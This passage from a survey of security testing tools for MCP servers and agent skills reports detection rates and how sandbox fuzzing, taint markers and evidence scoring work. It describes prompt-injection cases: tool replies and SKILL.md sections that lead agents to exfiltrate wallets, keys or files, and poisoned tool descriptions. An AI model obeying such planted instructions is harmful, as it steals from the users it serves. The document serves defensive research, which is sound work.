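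| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Malicious servers caught | Marketplace servers flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 81.8% | 91.0% | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 75.0% | 69.4% | 577 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan (Invariant Labs) | 60.5% | 58.2% | 212 | 0 |

Connor's main advantage over AI-Infra-Guard is fewer false alarms, since the two caught almost the same share of malicious servers. Connor raised only two in the first test. One was for a music downloader that accepts any web address. The other was for an image tool that returned empty replies, which led the agent to try downloading the images with its own command.

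Connor missed 12 malicious servers: three of the 114 that its developers had written and nine of the 20 from other groups. Huang and colleagues consider eight of those nine outside Connor's scope, because the servers leaked only built-in test data or returned false information such as invented share prices. Even so, the 91.1% mostly reflects Connor's performance on attacks that its own developers designed.

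One of the two malicious marketplace servers offered a PDF reader with hidden code that gave an outsider control of the machine. The other offered a to-do list. When the agent asked for the list, the reply included an instruction to call a second tool to diagnose a supposed system error, and that tool searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent out their contents. Someone who called only the first tool would have seen only text.

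Several of the seven false alarms in the marketplace test occurred because the agent improvised. For example, if a tool is supposed to preview changes to code that doesn't exist, the agent may create test files, which conflicts with the claim that the tool modifies nothing. The other scanners' alerts revealed no further malicious servers, but there may be some among the servers that no scanner flagged. The sample was also narrow, since only 1,802 of the 13,526 marketplace servers were written in Python or JavaScript and ran without extra setup.

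Harmful text can stay dormant because the test agent ignores it. In an earlier experiment, the researchers hid instructions in tool descriptions to make agents misuse the host's own tools. In Cursor, these attacks succeeded in 66.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 40% with GPT-5. None succeeded in Claude Desktop. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.0 as Connor's test agent because it was the most likely to obey. Connor still missed some attacks of this kind because the agent didn't act on them.

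Connor also writes its requests for one tool at a time, so it can miss harm that requires a particular sequence of tools. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tested chains of tools in 20 agent applications and found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. About 83% of the vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

### Corvus: testing 414 servers on the internet

Corvus tests remote servers without needing their code. Padilla (2026) used it in *Exposed by Design* on servers that anyone could reach over the internet. In July 2026, a companion program searched eleven sources, including tool directories and public records of website certificates, and confirmed 640 live MCP servers. Corvus fully tested 414 of them. The rest rejected its requests, sent replies it couldn't process or went offline first.

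Corvus has 34 modules, of which 13 examine information such as descriptions and schemas, and 21 send test requests. Many of these requests put fixed payloads (prepared test strings) into the tools' arguments to find out whether a server passes text unchecked to a database or a command line. Corvus looks for signs of this in the reply, such as the string itself, a revealing error message or an unusual delay.

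Other requests are malformed, for example with a wrong version number, a missing identifier or the name of an operation that doesn't exist. A server should answer these with a standard error. Corvus records a finding if the reply instead reveals internal file paths or details of the program. Padilla didn't run the modules that test whether a server can be overloaded, because they could have disrupted real services.

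Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers. In one case, a document-search tool passed the user's text straight into a database query. A test string produced a much larger reply than an ordinary search, which showed that the text had changed the query. Like a logic bomb, this flaw can stay hidden through any number of normal searches.

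Another server had a tool for fetching web pages. When Corvus gave this tool the address of an internal cloud service that can hold credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla concludes that the server could reach that service. The delay is weaker evidence than a returned document would be, since a failed connection attempt can also be slow.

The modules flagged many more servers than the 68 reports suggest. They flagged 52 for their handling of malformed messages and 38 for possible command injection, in which a tool runs part of its input as a command. Padilla hasn't measured how often these flags are correct, so the counts are only estimates. The study also found that 380 of the 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for controlling access, although some used passwords or keys instead.

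Results like these go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later.

### Asking for the tool list twice

One Corvus module looks for servers that change their tools. It requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls one tool, and then requests the list again. As published, the module makes fewer than the three tool calls that Deadbugz needed. Other Corvus modules also call tools, so the total might still pass three, depending on the modules' order.

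Even then, the module might not detect the change. It compares the tools' names and schemas, but Deadbugz altered their descriptions. It also ignores changes the server has announced. Corvus separately searches descriptions for 47 known patterns of hidden instructions. This search could catch the altered text if it was already there when Corvus read the list.

Padilla reports 47 servers with signs of "tool poisoning", a category that includes both descriptions that were harmful from the start and tools that changed later. Padilla gives no separate figure for the second group, so the study doesn't show how common servers like Deadbugz are.

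The current draft of the Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers from changing their set of tools as a side effect of other requests. The set may still change over time, for instance after an update, or depend on the user's permissions. A difference between two lists is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack. Testers also have to make sure they request a new list each time, because clients may now keep a saved copy for as long as the server allows.

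Calling a tool more often before the second request would catch higher thresholds, but 100 calls would still miss a threshold of 101.

### Recording what local servers do

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that runs a local server in a Docker container. A fuzzer puts preset strings into the arguments of the server's tools while eBPF, the Linux feature that DySec also uses, records system calls, file access and network connections.

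In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, this method flagged all nine, while the same tool's scan of the source code flagged only two. This difference overstates the method's advantage, because the code scan supports only Python and the seven servers it missed were written in JavaScript.

The test also included no harmless servers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although one had outdated packages and another had malicious tools. The score may therefore reflect activity common to all five servers rather than their particular flaws.

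SandScope, the system in the MCP-SandboxScan paper, traces planted strings instead. At least one of these strings reached the output for the language model in 12 of the 33 repositories that Tan and colleagues tested most thoroughly.

Some of these results are more worrying than others. One server returned a planted value from its environment settings, where a real user might keep a password, while another only repeated a made-up identifier in an error message. The strings show where data can go, but a person must judge whether that is acceptable.

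### ToolFuzz: user requests that make a tool fail

A failure found by calling a tool directly may never occur in practice, because an agent might never choose the arguments that trigger it. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for ordinary user requests that lead an agent to make the failing call.

One ToolFuzz example is a map-search tool that rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its description. ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool and finds that a long list of addresses causes an error. A language model then writes a user request containing those addresses. ToolFuzz gives the request to an agent and keeps it only if the agent's call also fails.

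The researchers tested ToolFuzz on 32 public tools and 35 that they had written. It found about as many errors as a language model that wrote requests from the tool's documentation or code, but used far fewer requests. ToolFuzz found 41 different errors with 3,297 requests. The language model found 38 with 28,824 requests when given only the tool's description, and 42 with 20,440 when also given the source code.

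ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers by asking for the same thing in different words. Of four requests for food shops near San Jose, only the one containing "supermarket" produced any results. This is because the example code searches for buildings only if the query contains one of a few words, including "supermarket", and otherwise searches for natural features. Rewording a request, as Connor does, can be enough to reach another branch.

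This second method is less reliable. Milev and colleagues checked its 1,156 reports by hand and found that 46% were false alarms. Both methods look for errors and wrong answers rather than harmful effects, so they might miss a tool that successfully deleted the wrong folder.

### What changes between calls

The five systems vary different conditions, and each can set off only triggers that depend on the conditions it varies.

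| System | Arguments | Call order | Time | Environment or stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | Chosen by an agent from reworded requests | Chosen by the agent, with requests for one tool at a time | No change reported | One simulated host |
| Corvus | Fixed payloads | One call between two requests for the tool list | A 30-second wait as an alternative to the call | Outside the tester's control |
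| mcp-sec-audit | Preset payloads | No planned variation reported | No change reported | One container setup |
| SandScope | Built from the schema | Tools ranked by how informative and safe they look | No change reported | Planted settings and files |
| ToolFuzz | Generated values and reworded requests | One tool at a time | No change reported | No planned variation reported |

None of the five papers reports moving the clock forward to look for date triggers. A tester could do this for a local server, as with the NuGet packages. The tester can't change a remote server's clock, so they would have to repeat the test until the date arrived.

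## SkillDetonate: letting an AI agent run the instructions

Connor and Corvus test tools that an agent calls with arguments, but an agent skill has no such interface. Part of a skill is written as prose instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and a language model carries them out instead of an interpreter.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PowerPoint skill whose SKILL.md has separate sections for creating a presentation from scratch, creating one from a template and editing an existing one. The harmful step is in the editing section, which tells the agent to run a "backup" script after every edit. The script uploads the presentation to an outside server. If a tester asks for a new presentation, the agent follows a different section and never runs the script.

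This trigger is in a heading of SKILL.md, which code coverage doesn't measure. The script itself checks only whether the caller has named a file, so a tester who ran it directly on any file would execute nearly every line but learn nothing about when an agent would use it.

At a branch like this, the agent judges whether the written condition holds, then decides whether to follow the instruction and has a lot of freedom in how to follow it. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 followed 40 skills, and at most about 3% of the commands it issued matched a documented one word for word. Just over a third were of a kind that appeared in none of the document's code examples. Another run of the same skill might therefore produce different commands.

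### One minute each for 4,287 suspicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious skills among 98,380 they collected from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running code. They mostly used fixed rules, with help from the language model GPT-5.2 for the instructions. The search left 4,287 candidates.

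The researchers ran each candidate skill in a Docker container for up to 60 seconds. They put fake keys for online services and other computers in the container so they could see a theft without losing real ones. They started each skill through its documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and hostile inputs. Each skill got three to five tries, which would average 20 seconds or less if the time limit covered all of them together.

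In these runs, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign, such as sending out a fake key or contacting an undocumented domain. Two researchers reviewed these skills independently and confirmed one as malicious only if both judged that at least probable. They confirmed 157, all of which the registries later removed. One publisher had made 85 of the 157 from a single template.

Most of the harmful material was prose. Of the 632 security problems the researchers labeled in the confirmed skills, 84% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts, although the one large publisher strongly influences these shares.

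The other 4,130 candidates remain unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues write that these include an unknown number of dormant threats, because a one-minute run misses code that waits for a later date, a particular machine or a user action. One confirmed skill, Stealth Ops, downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights on a production machine outside working hours.

To estimate what they had missed, two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed skills. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the same proportions held for all the unconfirmed skills, about 3,850 would contain dormant triggers, nearly 25 times the number confirmed.

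That estimate is probably much too high. The three categories don't include harmless skills that happen to match a pattern, as a skill that only reads its own access key from the computer's settings could. The paper also reports no run in which these triggers fired. The paper's more cautious wording, "an unknown number", fits the evidence better.

### How SkillDetonate reaches a verdict

In the February study, people made the final decision about each skill. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, which reaches its verdict automatically. An agent carries out the skill's instructions, and SkillDetonate bases this verdict on the recorded effects rather than the agent's opinion of the skill.

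1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary agent in a Docker container. The researchers used OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, with a DeepSeek language model. The agent works on the skill in a single session.
2. A special file system handles every attempt to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. For a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as a key or a settings file with passwords, the agent gets a numbered marker instead of the contents. Any other file appears not to exist.
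3. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent to follow as well.
4. eBPF, the Linux feature that DySec uses, records file access, new processes and network activity. SkillDetonate uses this record to follow the markers. Once a process has read marked data, every file it writes counts as marked, even if the process has compressed or encrypted the data.
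5. SkillDetonate checks the record against two rules. Marked data must not go to a network address outside an approved list. The skill must also not write outside approved folders or install or run programs from untrusted sources. A skill that breaks a rule gets the verdict "malicious".

The markers make it possible to track sensitive data through the language model, which ordinary malware sandboxes don't have to do. An agent can read a password, keep it in the text it is working on and include it in a later command, but a system monitor can't follow the password through the model. If the agent is given only a marker in place of the password, and the marker appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

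Following the markers also reduces false alarms, because many harmless skills read sensitive files and use the network. With this part switched off, the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, while detection barely changed.

The rules cover only some consequential effects. The presentation skill's upload would break the first rule only if the tester had put presentations on the list of sensitive files. Buying something, or sending an email without any marked data, would probably break neither rule.

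### Detection rates and false alarms

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a set of 150 artificial malicious skills, and on real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a public test collection. They also made two disguised versions of each skill that kept the same harmful behavior. For comparison, they used a Cisco scanner that reads skills without running them, and asked the agent from step 1 whether each skill was malicious.

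| Skills flagged | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect, original | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| SkillJect, disguised (average) | 96% | 15% | 65% |
| Real malicious skills, original | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| Real malicious skills, disguised (average) | 87% | 10% | 68% |
| Harmless skills, all versions | 2% | 11% | 14% |

Cisco's scanner caught more of the real skills in their original form than SkillDetonate did, but it missed nearly all the disguised ones. SkillDetonate's results hardly changed, since a disguise doesn't alter what the skill does when an agent follows it. SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for the scanner.

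The 88% detection rate may be too optimistic. *MalSkillBench* has 703 real malicious skills, and the researchers kept only the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. Excluding the others seems more likely to have raised the rate than lowered it, because a system that relies on running skills would tend to miss the ones that don't run. The researchers argue instead that the exclusion makes their rate a lower bound. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 excluded skills, it would have detected about 78% of the original 703.

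The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It is based on three false alarms on 150 harmless skills, which appear to be only 50 different skills in three versions each. The paper gives no rate for real harmless skills. A legitimate clean-up skill could easily cause a false alarm by deleting files outside the approved folders at the user's request.

### Instructions that the agent did not follow

The researchers looked for the cause of every miss among the real skills. In most cases, the agent had read the harmful instruction but not carried it out. Other skills did nothing because they needed a server that no longer existed, an access key or an account. The few remaining skills ran past the 15-minute limit.

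In the largest group, the agent either judged that a written condition didn't apply or declined to follow the instruction. The paper doesn't report how often each happened. A tester could address the first problem by changing the task, for example by asking the agent to edit a presentation instead of creating one. The second may require a more obedient model, because an agent that is good at refusing harmful instructions is safer for users but less useful for this kind of test. For this reason, Connor uses the model most likely to follow hidden instructions.

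Ji and colleagues attribute these misses to limited path coverage, not a flaw in the detector. That is a fair account of the cause, but the result for the user is the same. A "safe" verdict means only that one agent broke no rules in one session.

The researchers suggest training a special agent to follow every written branch, much as X-Force and PMP force branches in binaries, but they have not built or tested one. Such an agent could have the same problem with infeasible paths. For example, the presentation skill's instructions for working with and without a template can't both apply to the same new presentation. And if the special agent followed an instruction that ordinary agents refuse, the run would show the behavior written into the skill, but not what would happen to a user.

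The researchers also suggest running each skill several times with differently worded requests and imitating the outside services it needs.

Another option is to analyze the prose without running it. Zhao and colleagues' system uses a language model to translate each written step into simple program-like statements for actions such as reading a file and sending its contents to an address. It then links these statements to the skill's scripts. The analysis therefore covers the presentation skill's editing section regardless of what a user would have asked for. In a check on steps from 400 real skills, five models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% correctly.

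In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the system caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, but about one in five of its alarms was false. It also can't show whether an agent would obey an instruction.

### Using the text to choose the tests

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model read the skill and list actions that might go beyond its stated purpose, along with the conditions for each one. For each action, it then writes a task that should lead to it and adds whatever the conditions require, such as a decoy file or password. It runs each task in four combinations, with and without the skill and with and without the decoy. The runs without the skill show what the agent would have done anyway.

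The documentation for one skill, Oura Briefing, said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, without confirming anything. The agent deleted files there only when it had the skill, whose clean-up script contained no confirmation check. Another scanner had relied on the documentation and rated the skill as normal.

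SkillSentry caught 96% and 95% of the harmful skills in two collections, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 2%. When it ran the skills without reading them first, it caught only 8% and 4%, because the tasks rarely met the hidden conditions. Judging by the round percentages, this comparison probably used only about 25 harmful skills from each collection, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

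The 4% is far below SkillDetonate's 88%, although both figures involve skills from *MalSkillBench*. The samples were different, and SkillSentry requires stronger proof. It counts an effect only if the action was completed, happened only with the skill and went beyond the skill's purpose. The tasks testers give an agent and the evidence they accept can therefore matter as much as whether they run the skill at all.

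If a test never reaches the suspicious action, SkillSentry reports the result as "unresolved" rather than safe. This is sensible for skills because an instruction that one agent skips may still affect the next user.

### When an agent says that it refused

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) explicitly accepts only records of system activity, network traffic or changed files as evidence that a behavior occurred. Agents often explain what they are doing, but an agent's statement that it refused or skipped a step doesn't count as an observation of the behavior.

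The rule matters especially in their system because the agent in the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8, is supposed to avoid anything dangerous. It runs safe steps such as setup checks and trial runs, skips unsafe instructions, and notes what it skipped and why. SkillDetonate's agent, by contrast, can carry out a theft because the secrets are only markers.

If the agent reports that it refused to send out the user's passwords, that doesn't show that the skill sent any or even tried to. An instruction in SKILL.md to send them would be evidence that the skill was meant to do so. Without one, the agent may have misunderstood something or merely mentioned the danger. The system therefore multiplies the severity of each finding by a factor that depends on the evidence. For an action with the top severity of 100, the scores are as follows.

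| Evidence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only a statement by the agent | 100 × 0.45, with a maximum of 25 | 25 |
| A matching instruction or command in the skill | 100 × 0.70 | 70 |
| A clearly dangerous command in the skill that the agent blocked | 100 × 0.85 | 85 |
| The action itself in the system's records | 100 × 1.00 | 100 |

A skill's total is its highest score plus a tenth of each of the others, with a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. The threshold for treating a skill as malicious is 35, so a bare statement can't reach it alone. Truong-Le and colleagues calibrated the sandbox analysis on a separate set of 560 skills, but they didn't test how much the results depend on the individual factors and limits.

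*MalSkillBench*, by contrast, accepts a refusal as evidence that an artificial skill contains a hidden instruction for the agent. A run counts if the agent either obeyed the instruction or noticed it and refused. This is reasonable for that purpose, but a refusal doesn't show what damage the skill would do.

### What each layer added

The system has three layers. The static layer searches a skill's files with 58,674 rules, and the dynamic layer runs the skill in the sandbox. In the third layer, a group of language models reads the skill and the evidence and gives a verdict. The researchers tested four combinations on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

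| Evidence given to the final models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox evidence helped most, adding nine correct detections over the skill's content alone and removing 16 of the 21 false alarms. The static findings made the final models too cautious when used without sandbox evidence, but added five correct detections when combined with it. In its default setting, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the same malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones.

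These results don't prove that watching the skills run caused the improvement. The sandbox evidence also includes Claude Opus 4.8's notes on what it skipped and why, while the final verdict comes from Qwen models that are probably weaker. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a better model read the instructions. Giving the Qwen models the system records without the agent's notes would help separate the two effects.

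The final verdict can also contradict the sandbox evidence. One of the five false alarms was for research-lookup, a skill that installs a program from its supplier and uses an access key for an online service. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold, and one finding in the report described the installation as harmless. The final models still classified the skill as malicious, with a score of 92.

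The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox only once, for up to five minutes, so their results can't show how often the agent would have followed different instructions on a second attempt.
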